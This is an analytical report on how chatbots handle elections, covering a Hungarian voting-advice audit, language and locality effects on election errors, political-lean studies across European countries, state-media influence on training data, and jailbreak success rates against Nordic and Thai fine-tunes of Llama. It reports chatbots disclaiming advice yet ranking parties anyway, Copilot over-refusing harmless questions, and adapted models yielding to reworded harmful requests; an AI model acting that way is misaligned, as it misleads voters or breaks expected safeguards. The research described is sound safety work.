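Outdated knowledge explains much of what happened in Hungary. Tisza rose to prominence only in 2024, when Magyar joined it. DK, Momentum and MSZP, which appeared in ChatGPT's answers, all belonged to the alliance that ran against Orbán in 2022. Despite its headline, *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia* ("AI steered Hungarians towards Viktor Orbán"), Rónay's (2026) article in the newspaper *Népszava* attributes the answers to an old picture of Hungarian politics rather than support for Orbán. Models had some fifteen years of government communication, news and analysis about Fidesz to learn from, and much less about Tisza.

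Gemini's results suggest a second gap in knowledge, probably a shortage of reliable information about Tisza's positions. Gemini gave Tisza a percentage in 90% of its answers, so it could recognize the party, but it put Tisza first for the matching profile only once in ten tries. A newer list of parties would therefore have helped ChatGPT more than Gemini.

The parties' newness can't explain the Dutch results, because the SGP dates from 1918 and the CDA led Dutch governments for much of the past half-century. Germany's Die Linke isn't new either. In Hungary, ChatGPT scored the MKKP, a satirical party registered in 2014, in only one of twenty answers.

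A party's prominence in the training text better explains these cases. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the two largest groups in the outgoing Dutch parliament, and the AfD has received a great deal of media attention. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data than Die Linke or the BSW. But prominence can't be the only cause. The CDU/CSU and SPD have dominated German politics since the war, yet Gemini didn't recommend them far too often. The VVD, which led the Dutch government from 2010 to 2024, seldom came first.

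Perhaps the chatbots matched voters to the party best known for taking their side on an issue. In the invented example, Party B takes the toughest line on immigration, although Party A is closer to the voter. A model that associates tighter limits on immigration with Party B might recommend it to anyone who wants even slightly tighter limits. That would explain why chatbots recommended the AfD in Germany and the PVV in the Netherlands to moderately right-wing voters. Atkinson and Saproza mention a similar possibility, that Gemini followed a "directional" logic, in which voters prefer the party that pushes hardest in their direction. But a directional rule should favour Die Linke over the SPD for left-wing voters, and Gemini favoured the SPD. Aoombination of strong positions and prominence explains the results better, but none of the three tests isolates the effect of either.

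Political preference is the weakest explanation for the bias. University of Copenhagen researchers found popular chatbots to be centrist or left of centre (*Researchers*, 2026), so a bias towards the AfD, the PVV or Fidesz would be surprising. ChatGPT sent Tisza supporters mostly to DK and Momentum, two other opponents of Orbán, and not to Fidesz. This could have helped Fidesz by splitting the opposition vote, even if the model did not favour Fidesz. In *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI* (Arning, 2026), Liberties reported no sign that the bias was deliberate and left its cause open. It has not claimed that the chatbots affected the result.

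### What this means for even-handedness training

Neither chatbot was even-handed in Hungary. Both were far more accurate about Fidesz than about Tisza, and Gemini gave an explicit recommendation only to users with the Fidesz profile. But we can't tell from the audit whether training in even-handedness failed to carry over to Hungarian, because a model that had learned to treat every party fairly could still leave out one it had little information about.

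Some of the trained caution seems to have carried over. Simon reports in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, a summary of the full study, that both chatbots often told users they couldn't advise them how to vote or calculate an exact match, then ranked the parties or pointed out the best match anyway. Such a disclaimer may make the advice more persuasive, because users could take the caution as a sign of care.

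Anthropic's paired-prompt test, which compares replies to requests from opposing sides, would probably miss this kind of bias. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against Tisza's policies and still leave the party out of voting advice. To find omissions, testers need open questions that don't name the parties and a correct list of parties to check the answers against.

A few additions to the Hungarian audit would help separate the possible causes:

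- The researchers could ask every question in English as well, to see whether the language is part of the problem.
- They could include all five parties' positions in the prompt. The chatbot would then only have to compare them, and if it still missed Tisza, missing knowledge couldn't be the cause.
- They could repeat that test with the names replaced by letters. If the chatbot matched "Party C" correctly but not Tisza, its associations with the name would be distorting the result.

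Running each version with and without web search would also show how much of the problem search can fix. A single search in March 2026 would have found plenty of news about Tisza, though perhaps not its position on every Voksmonitor question.

Until chatbots do better on such tests, the safest answer to a request for voting advice is probably a link to a local voting advice application. Simon recommends this, and argues that companies shouldn't offer personalised voting advice unless it meets high standards of accuracy, consistency and transparency. According to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026), Liberties also wants the EU to regulate the chatbots as very large search engines, which must assess and reduce risks to elections. The German results are a reason not to ban chatbot voting advice outright. A chatbot that used a checked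 table of party positions and a published formula could keep much of the benefit for people who would never open a voting advice application.

OpenAI's policy has been stricter than ChatGPT's behaviour in Hungary. Atkinson and Saproza note that before the 2024 American election, the company wrote that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". But they found that the models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed.

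The companies defended their products in May 2026, after BBC journalists found inaccurate and confusing voting advice before the Welsh parliament election. Summer reported in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* that OpenAI defended ChatGPT's answers as accurate and objective, while conceding that it can get things wrong. Google's response was that it had built Gemini to present politics in a balanced way, and Microsoft said Copilot encouraged users to check details. Checking would help a Hungarian user who noticed a wrong percentage, but an answer that never mentions Tisza contains no details about the party to check.

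## Whether language or locality causes election errors

When ChatGPT left Tisza out of its voting advice, it was answering in a smaller language about a smaller country's politics. Either could have caused the failure, and most election audits also mix the two. To separate them, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed, which a few tests partly do.

| | Widely covered politics | Local politics |
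|---|---|---|
| **Well-resourced language** | Voting rules in US states, asked in English and Spanish | Scottish constituencies, asked in English |
| **Smaller language** | The 2024 EU and US elections, asked in Greek, Romanian and others (tests of blocking only) | Hungarian voting advice, with no English version for comparison |

### The same questions in English and Spanish

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, varied the language while keeping the place fixed. It asked six chatbots about voting in ten American states, in both English and Spanish (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each state, ISD wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as how to register, and five that contained or hinted at a false or misleading claim. The chatbots gave 2,400 answers, all in June 2026 and with web search available.

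Before grading, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer to every ordinary question. A language model then flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts made the final decisions.

| Answers to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Right at the core, but incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 26% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

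The gap in complete answers is 16 percentage points, and nearly two thirds of it comes from omissions. For example, a Spanish answer might explain which ID to bring but not mention that a voter without ID can cast a provisional ballot, so a voter who follows that answer could still lose their vote.

All six chatbots did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. Each chatbot answered 150 ordinary questions once in each language, so GPT-5.5's drop could be due to chance, but Muse Spark's is too large for that.

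Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the same chatbots gave fuller answers in English. Some of the problems came from literal translation, which blurred the difference between a polling place and a county election office. Chatbots may also search less in Spanish. On the questions with misleading claims, one in six Spanish answers had no links to sources, compared with about 3% in English. On the ordinary questions, fewer than one in ten Spanish answers without sources were complete.

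The chatbots resisted misleading claims almost equally well in both languages. They refuted 91% in English and 89% in Spanish, and endorsed only 4 and 7 out of 300. This is good evidence that one part of honesty, correcting a user's false belief, can carry over to another language. But most were well-known claims about American election fraud that journalists have debunked many times, and De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for new or very local rumours. In addition, a language model graded the answers, and people checked only 5% of them.

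### What the Spanish gap means for smaller languages

Spanish is one of the largest languages on the web, so accuracy could drop more in a language with much less text. De la Fuente and colleagues expect similar gaps in other languages, though they didn't test any.

When a Spanish speaker asks about Ohio, however, the chatbot has to translate the rules, because Ohio's election law is in English. It doesn't have to do this for a Latvian speaker asking about Latvia, which publishes its rules in Latvian. A closer European parallel would be a Russian speaker asking about Latvian elections, or a Hungarian speaker in Slovakia asking about Slovak ones. The Spanish result is a direct warning for those voters but a weaker one for Latvian speakers, because their chatbot can find the official page in the language of the question.

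The study's error rates also varied by state. Across both languages, 7% of the answers about Georgia were outdated or wrong, compared with 28% of those about Ohio. This 21-point gap is more than three times the six-point gap between English and Spanish, but it somewhat exaggerates the effect of place because it compares the best and worst of ten states, and about half the questions varied by state. Individual errors also suggest that place matters. Arizona now gives voters five calendar days after the election to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot, but five of the six chatbots gave the old limit of five business days, even when asked in English.

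### Scottish constituencies, in English

Before the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May 2026, the British think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on much more local questions (*Electoral Hallucinations*, 2026). Robinson (2026), in *A Scottish Post*, reports that the researchers put 75 questions about three real constituencies to each service, all on 27 March.

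Factual errors appeared in 34.1% of the answers. About a quarter of all answers were partly right, and nearly 9% were entirely wrong. The error rate was 9% for Grok, 22% for Gemini, 46% for ChatGPT and 56% for Replika. Leaving out Replika, a companion chatbot that few people would choose for election questions, lowers the average to about 29%. The fivefold difference between Grok and ChatGPT can't come from language or place, since both answered in English about the same constituencies.

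Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* (2026) lists some of the errors. Services gave the wrong election date, invented a candidate, and made up an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal. They also gave wrong information about voter ID. According to Robinson, they told voters that they needed it.

The ID error probably came from confusing two kinds of election. Voters in Scotland need photo ID for a UK general election but not for a Scottish Parliament election, and a chatbot trained on far more text about the first could easily apply its rule to the second. Sharing a language with a larger political system may make this kind of mistake more likely. Austrian voters, for instance, might be given German rules. The risk is lower for Latvian and Hungarian voters, since no larger country publishes its election rules mainly in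 their languages.

Demos's 34.1% figure doesn't show that asking about local politics causes more errors, because there is no matching figure for a better-covered election. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a similar rate from a Forum AI study that didn't concentrate on small places. In that study, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. The two studies used different questions and graders, so the similar rates don't show that locality makes no difference either.

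### Voting rules and candidate lists in the United States

American tests with simpler questions gave much better results. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the US nonprofit States United, covers the free version of ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google Search. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 answers.

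Google's results improved partly because, from about 2 February, it often replaced its written answers to election questions with a list of links. All 79 answers collected through one of the test accounts were lists of links, which can hardly contain a false statement. ChatGPT continued to write full answers, so its result of zero errors is more informative. The second round also differed from the first in covering three states instead of six and using a wider set of questions.

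Even that zero depends on which questions were asked. States United asked questions such as when the general election is. ISD asked what happens if a signature doesn't match, and found 12% of English answers outdated or wrong four months later. A test in October found a similar rate. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), summarising a story by the broadcaster NPR, reports that 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. ChatGPT was wrong on about one in ten voting questions. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

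Chatbots did worse on questions about candidates. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers. The comparison between states comes closest to isolating the effect of place, because the researchers asked the same two services the same question in the same language. Excluding answers that contained only links, the lists were incomplete in every answer about Arizona, 78% of those about Michigan and 44% of those about Pennsylvania. The number of answers per state was small, so the exact percentages mean little.

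Arizona is well known, but it had at least nine declared candidates at the time, and more could still register. Local politics may therefore be hard for reasons that have little to do with how well known a place is. A long list of names gives a chatbot more to leave out, and older pages become wrong as the list changes. Both problems are common in countries with many parties.

Problems with local detail continued up to the American midterm elections in November. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) reports that a *Washington Post* investigation of AI-written voter guides found fictional races, misidentified candidates and wrong congressional districts. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) reports that a review of 3,000 such guides found chatbots getting basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%.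 Answers about a particular district can still be wrong even in a well-resourced language and with heavy political coverage.

### Copilot's election filter in 2024

Some differences between languages come from a chatbot's safeguards rather than its knowledge. In May 2024, Microsoft appears to have added a filter to its Copilot chatbot that replaced answers to election questions with a stock message. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested how often the filter worked. They wrote 50 questions that citizens might ask about that year's European Parliament election and 50 about the US presidential election, translated them into nine other languages, and asked each one twice.

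Copilot blocked 93% of the English questions about the European election, but only 28% of the Dutch ones and 23% of the Greek ones. For the American election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. The amount of text in a language can't explain this, since Copilot did worse in German than in Polish, which has less text. Stanusch and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft lacked data for some languages, made a technical mistake or chose to treat them differently.

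These tests varied the election as well as the language. Across all ten languages, Copilot's blocking rates for the American and European elections differed by only two percentage points on 20 nearly identical questions. Language therefore mattered far more than the election overall, but not in every case. In Dutch, Copilot blocked 45% of these questions about the American election and 25% of those about the European one. In a separate test in five languages, it blocked 91% of prompts with American election terms and 72% of prompts with European ones. A filter built mainly around American examples would produce that pattern, though the study doesn't establish how Microsoft built it.

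The filter was separate from the model, so its failures are not evidence about refusals learned in training. Most of the questions were harmless, so much of the blocking in English was over-refusal. Stanusch and colleagues still prefer strict blocking to unreliable answers. ChatGPT, which blocked very little, wrongly stated that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

Three months later, the researchers repeated the European questions in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. Copilot now blocked only about 30% of them in each language. The gap between languages had closed mainly because blocking had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish.

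Google's filter did not last everywhere either. Gemini blocked 98% of the election questions in the 2024 tests, but in April 2025 it answered every question researchers asked about Sri Lanka's local elections. The 2024 figures therefore show how unevenly companies applied a safeguard across Europe, but they are a poor guide to what the same chatbots do now.

### Local politics in a small language

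None of these studies put the same questions about a small country's politics to a chatbot in both that country's language and English, but the Sri Lankan test did. Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design?* (2025) put 16 questions about the electoral process to four chatbots in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Sinhala and Tamil both have far less text on the web than Danish.

| Language | Correct | Partly correct | False or misleading |
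|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala | 71.9% | 10.9% | 17.2% |
| English | 68.8% | 6.2% | 21.9% |
| Tamil | 64.1% | 14.1% | 21.9% |

The chatbots gave 64 answers per language, with two more correct in Sinhala than in English and three more in English than in Tamil. Democracy Reporting International sees a clear linguistic inequality in these results, but the differences are too small to support that and could easily be chance. The results fit better with locality as the cause of the errors. Asking in English gave no visible advantage, and all four chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers about the main candidates. The election commission's website had no current list of candidates at the time, so even perfect Sinhala would have helped little.

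One error did vary with the language of the question. Asked in Tamil how to register, all four chatbots described the online process correctly but also sent voters to regional offices, where they could not register for this election. Four chatbots from different companies are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so they may have relied on the same outdated Tamil text.

A European version would test a chatbot on, for example, a Latvian municipal election and an American election, each in both Latvian and English. Results from three of the four combinations would not be enough to predict the fourth. If the chatbot made errors in 5% of its English answers about America, 10% of its Latvian answers about America and 25% of its English answers about Latvia, simply adding the effects of language and locality would predict errors in 30% of its Latvian answers about Latvia. But the rate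 could be below 25%, because a search in Latvian is more likely to find the election commission's own pages. It could also be 50%, if weak Latvian makes the chatbot worse at detecting outdated pages.

Whether a Latvian voter should switch to English depends on the rate. If it is 50%, switching would halve the errors, but if it is 20%, switching would increase them.

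## Political leaning in Denmark and in parliamentary votes

A chatbot could get every polling date and candidate list right and still favour one side. Several research teams have tried to measure where models stand in a country's politics, usually by giving them a questionnaire or asking them to vote on real proposals. Most place the models at the centre or left of it. A lean alone doesn't show that training in even-handedness, done mostly in English, failed to carry over.

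### Where chatbots landed in Danish politics

In February and March 2026, around the time of Denmark's general election, researchers led by Stephanie Brandl at the University of Copenhagen tested the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, along with Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models. They asked each model for its position on statements from the candidate tests run by Altinget, a Danish political news site. The tests work like voting advice applications but match voters to individual candidates. The researchers placed the answers on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

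On the 2022 test, all the models were at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. The university's announcement doesn't give each model's position or compare Danish prompts with English ones.

The researchers also asked the models for voting advice on behalf of fictitious voters, whose views they took from real candidates' answers. The models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the free-market right. Some models never put the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the anti-immigration Denmark Democrats first.

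These results suggest that a model's own answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to the voting advice it will give. If the models had recommended the parties closest to their own answers, they would have favoured the Social Democrats or The Alternative, and certainly not Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state. Atkinson and Saproza found a similar mismatch in Germany, where Gemini recommended the far-right AfD too often.

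The models received no background information and had to rely on their training, so missing knowledge may explain some of their Danish advice. Brandl points out that most chatbots are trained mainly on English-language sources, so nobody knows how much Danish politics their training covered. But the age of the parties explains little. The Denmark Democrats and the Moderates both first stood in a general election in 2022, yet some models never put the Denmark Democrats first, while the Moderates came up too often.

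The favourites have not been stable either. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024), a study of ChatGPT and Gemini before the 2024 European elections, includes scores for how strongly a chatbot recommended each of eight Danish parties. The Social Democrats had the highest average, 7.6, followed by Venstre with 7.2. The Red–Green Alliance came second to last, with 5.5. By 2026 the models had changed, but so had the task, from scoring parties in general to matching them to particular voters.

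### Asking models to vote on real motions

Voting questionnaires usually have between 20 and 65 statements, so the choice of statements matters a lot, and a small change of wording can reverse a model's answer. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instead used thousands of motions that national parliaments had voted on. They removed each motion's preamble, which often contains persuasive language, and kept only the part that proposes an action. The model then had to reply "for" or "against" in the country's language. For Spain, it could also abstain.

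| Country | Years | Motions | Parties | Models agreed most with | Models agreed least with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 | Socialists, Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA, DENK | PVV, Forum for Democracy |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 | Left-wing parties | People's Party, Vox |

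Chen and colleagues placed language models and parties on one map using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists score Europe's parties from 0 to 10. One scale covers economic policy from left to right. The other covers social and cultural questions, from green and libertarian positions at the low end to traditional and nationalist ones at the high end. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's two scores from its votes, then applied it to each language model's votes to find that model's position on the map.

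The test of the method left out one party at a time and predicted its scores from the others. The predictions accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the experts' scores, a strong result for only 9 to 15 parties per country. But the method has only been shown to work for parties, which vote with some discipline. It may work less well for a small language model whose votes are partly noise.

In Norway the models landed near the left-wing parties, and in Spain between the moderate left and the centre. The Dutch placement is less clear. The models scored roughly 4 to 6 on the economic scale, which Chen and colleagues call centre-left, although 5 is the midpoint. On the cultural scale they scored 5 to 6, near the Christian democratic CDA, while the Dutch progressive parties scored 1 to 2. This placement fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that models hold "liberal-progressive" values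 in all three countries. The direct count of matching votes supports that conclusion better, since the models' votes in the Netherlands matched those of the left most often.

A tendency to approve motions could produce some of the same pattern. A model that approved nearly every motion would agree most with the parties that support the most motions. If those parties are on the left, the model would look left-wing without having any consistent view. Some of the models seem to have tendencies of this kind. For example, Llama2-7B and Falcon3-7B became more willing to approve Spanish motions when told that a party had proposed them, regardless of which party was named.

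The models are also old and mostly small. The newest OpenAI model is GPT-4o mini, and most of the open ones have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Rewording the instructions sometimes changed the smaller models' votes, though the overall pattern held. Two models were each adapted for one language, NorskGPT for Norwegian and Aguila-7B for Spanish, and they leaned much the same way as the rest.

### What changed when a motion had a party's name on it

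In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the text of each motion fixed and told the model which party it came from, trying every party in turn. They measured the effect with an index:

$$
\text{EBI}(p)=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{i,p}-r_{i,0}\right)
$$

*n* is the number of motions, and *r* is 1 if the model votes for a motion and 0 if it votes against. The first *r* is the vote on the motion with party *p*'s name attached, and the second is the vote on the same motion with no party name. If a model voted for 600 of 1,000 motions with no party name and 520 of the same motions with the PVV's name, its index for the PVV would be −8%.

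Parties on the right lost support most clearly. These were the VVD, SGP, PVV and Forum for Democracy in the Netherlands; the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway; and the People's Party and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini showed the effect strongly in all three countries. Gains were generally smaller and less consistent. In the Dutch test, left and centre-left parties gained somewhat more than others, but Llama2-7B also favoured BBB, the farmers' party.

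A model that rejects a proposal it would have accepted from another party is treating the parties differently. This is more worrying than the lean itself, which is a position on policies such as higher taxes. A party's name can reveal what a vaguely worded motion is for, and human politicians vote this way too, which partly excuses the behaviour. Still, a citizen who asks for an assessment of a bill should get the same one whoever wrote it.

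The results don't clearly show that the effect is worse in smaller languages. Mistral-7B became much less supportive of a motion when it carried the name of almost any Norwegian party, but showed little of this in Dutch or Spanish. DeepSeek-7B's support, however, fell most for Spanish parties, even though Spanish has far more text than Norwegian or Dutch. NorskGPT wasn't reliably more supportive of Norwegian parties either. It favoured the Socialist Left but was less supportive when a motion carried the name of the far-left Red Party or the Conservatives.

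### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

In *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) linked about 22,000 European Parliament speeches in the EU's 24 official languages to 969 recorded votes. They gave a model the topic of a debate and one member's speech, and asked it to vote as that member would.

The models predicted votes most accurately for left-leaning and centrist groups, less accurately for the far right, and least accurately for the far left. Naming the speaker's political group in the prompt improved predictions for the far left and far right, so some of the errors came from missing context.

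A model can predict someone's vote without sharing their opinion, so the pattern may not reflect the left-to-centre bias that Yang and colleagues infer from it. A tendency to guess "for" could again explain some of it. Llama-3.2-3B was much better at identifying votes in favour than votes against. If the mainstream groups vote in favour more often than the groups at either end, such a model will predict their votes better whatever its politics. Llama's overall accuracy was 67%, barely above the 65% achieved by predicting, without using the speech, that each member votes as their group usually does.

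The speaker's labelled gender, which should matter little, also changed the accuracy. Mistral Large predicted 78% of the votes correctly when the researchers labelled every speaker a man and 71% when they labelled every speaker a woman. Yang and colleagues' main political results compare groups of members rather than languages, so they don't show whether a speech in Slovenian or Danish is harder to interpret than one in English.

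### How a different test moves the same models

Switzerland has two ready-made political tests that can be given to the same models. Smartvote is a voting advice questionnaire that most members of parliament have answered. The country also holds frequent referendums, each with an official booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire and asked nine leading ones to vote on 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026.

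On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with the left and least with the right. For each of eight leading models, Barmettler calculated the correlation between how far right a party is and how much the model agreed with it. (The ninth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the referendum questions in the main test.) The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed more with the centre and centre-right. The models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums. A model's position on one test didn't predict its position on the other.

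Barmettler suggests that models give progressive answers about abstract principles but more cautious ones when faced with a real decision. Barmettler also acknowledges that the answer format could have affected the size of this shift towards the centre, since the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only yes or no. Seeing a fuller case for both sides can't explain the shift, because the questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against each policy, while the main referendum prompts contained only a short summary.

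The referendum results were widely reported, so they may also have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss vote on 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 close ones, which is suspiciously high if the model wasn't drawing on the results. If a model's answers follow results from its training data, it will look centrist, because centrist parties are often on the winning side. Referendums held after the models were trained would be a cleaner test.

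Two models rarely voted for change. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. If most of the proposals had been progressive, Grok would have looked conservative, and vice versa.

In Sweden, researchers tested what models write rather than how they vote. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports on six models given 77 kinds of writing task, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The tasks covered 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election campaign and produced about 148,000 texts. Five models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. Grok was the exception, mainly on migration, crime and gender.

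GPT wrote mostly neutral and balanced texts in the Swedish study. In June, Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) had relayed a *Washington Post* analysis in which ChatGPT gave mostly left-leaning arguments, while Gemini overwhelmingly presented both sides. The tasks were different, and given the Swiss results, it would be rash to conclude from this contrast that ChatGPT is more even-handed about Sweden than about America.

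### Does a lean mean that the training failed to transfer?

If a current model leans left in Danish, that affects Danes, but it is a loss in transfer only if the model is more balanced in English. There is plenty of evidence that models lean left in English too. Barmettler reviews studies, many of them using American tests, that found this lean across dozens of models.

The leftward lean may even be a sign that training carried over. In an earlier University of Copenhagen article (2024), Brandl suggested that companies' efforts to make models uncontroversial may push them towards positions more common on the left. Barmettler cites research in which models started near the centre after pretraining and moved left during instruction tuning. If English examples caused that shift and it also appears in Norwegian or Danish, a trained tendency has transferred, though probably not one the developers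 intended.

*Large Means Left* (2025) found that, in Germany, models with more parameters had a stronger left-wing bias. Larger models usually have better German, so weak German is an unlikely cause of the bias. The finding may not hold everywhere, because Barmettler cites another study in which size didn't predict a model's political position.

A model can also have a political lean and still serve every side well, just as a civil servant can vote for one party and write good briefings for a minister from another. In the Swedish study, models told to argue for or against a proposal largely did so. Anthropic's paired-prompt test measures how well a model serves each side rather than the model's own opinions. A score in the exact centre on a questionnaire doesn't guarantee that a model will serve every party well.

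To find evidence of a loss specific to small languages, researchers would therefore have to test how a model treats parties rather than where it stands politically, and ask about the same parties in both Danish and English. They would also have to repeat the comparison in a country with a large language, such as Spain, in case any switch away from English has the same effect. The party-name experiment would suit this well. If putting Venstre's name on a motion lowered support for it by 8 points in both Danish and English, the model would be biased, but no more so in Danish than in English. If support fell by 8 points in Danish and 1 in English, with little difference between Spanish and English for Spanish parties, that would be good evidence of a loss.

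None of these studies tests whether models treat parties differently in a small national language than in another language. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of party names, but only in each country's own language. *Large Means Left* gave models the same questionnaire in German and English, and Barmettler cites a shift of 3.5 points between the two. But German is a large language, and the shift concerns the models' positions rather than their treatment of parties.

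Barmettler's own comparison doesn't include English, but it does include Romansh, which has only about 60,000 regular speakers. Consistency across the four Swiss languages ranged from 50% for Mistral to 98% for GPT-5.4. Mistral's answers therefore depended heavily on the language, but a leading model like GPT-5.4 can give nearly the same political answers even in a language far smaller than Latvian. However, if GPT-5.4 remembered the referendum results, that would also have made its answers more consistent.

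### Media freedom and answers that favour the government

The best comparison between English and national languages concerns governments rather than parties. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues studied 37 countries, each with a dominant language that few people speak elsewhere. They asked models about 135 politically sensitive questions per country, on its leaders, its institutions and the country itself. According to the project's page, *Cross-National Audit*, they asked each question in English and in the national language, translated the answers, and had a model judge which was more favourable.

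Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more likely than answers in English to favour those in power. In countries with a very free press there was little difference, and in some the national-language answers were slightly less favourable. The commercial models in the original study have since gone out of use, but *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, describes a new round with GPT-5.5 that covered 38 countries and found the same pattern.

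The likely reason is that governments that control the media also shape the text models learn from. The comparison between countries can't prove this, as UC San Diego stresses in its summary. Countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways that matter. Turkmenistan, one of the researchers' examples, has both tight censorship and very little online text in its language, and either could affect the answers.

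The researchers therefore studied China, whose language has plenty of text. In a large public training dataset, they found 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared substantial phrasing with state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but nearly a quarter of those that mentioned certain leaders or institutions. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer couldn't remove the material just by blocking official sources.

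They then continued training a small open model, Llama-2-13B, on state-coordinated Chinese text. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The effect was weaker in English. Text seen late in training tends to have more influence, so the same documents scattered through a commercial model's training data would probably matter less. But human raters judged commercial models' Chinese answers more favourable to China than their English ones in 75% of comparisons, and found no such difference on questions unrelated to China.

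The summaries of the study name no European country in the sample, but its general pattern implies different things for different parts of Europe. Denmark and Estonia have some of the freest media in the world, so there is little reason to expect more pro-government answers in Danish or Estonian than in English. This is also mild evidence against the idea that small languages generally make models politically biased.

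Hungary ranks much lower for press freedom. If the same process works there, Hungarian answers should be more favorable than English ones to Fidesz, whose government and allies dominated the country's media for years. The difference could persist now that Fidesz has lost power, because the old articles will stay in the training data. It would be consistent with the audit before the 2026 election, in which chatbots recognized the Fidesz profile better, though that audit had no English version.

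Web search doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because a chatbot may also find state media when it looks for sources. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that, for questions in the national language across 16 countries, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. The systems cited state-controlled outlets about as often as their traffic would predict and commercial ones much less often. This could happen without any preference for state media if commercial publishers block AI companies or charge for access.

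Russia and China account for most of the difference, so it is weak evidence about public broadcasters in places like Denmark. But Russian prompts drew 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English prompts did. A Russian speaker in Riga who asks a chatbot about the war or NATO in Russian could therefore get different sources than a neighbour who asks the same model in English.

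## What happens to refusals when a model is fine-tuned for another language

Training on a few thousand Chinese documents was enough to change how Llama-2 answered questions about China's government. Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the new text is harmless. This matters in small countries, where few developers can afford to build a model from scratch. Many instead adapt an open model such as Llama, either by continuing its pretraining on a large amount of raw text in their language or by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of chosen examples.

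### Nordic and Thai versions of Llama

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (October 2025), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested two national adaptations of Meta's Llama 3 8B: a Nordic model from the research institute AI Sweden, and Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX. They gave each model ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime, hate speech and self-harm, in 75 adversarially reworded versions each.

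| Model | Harmful answers to the ten plain requests | Attack success rate on the 750 reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 15.6% |
| Typhoon (Thai) | 1 | 34.0% |
| Nordic Llama | 5 | 70.8% |

Chae and colleagues say the adapted models' rates were two to three times the original's, but by their own counts, the Thai model's rate was 2.2 times the original's and the Nordic model's was 4.5 times.

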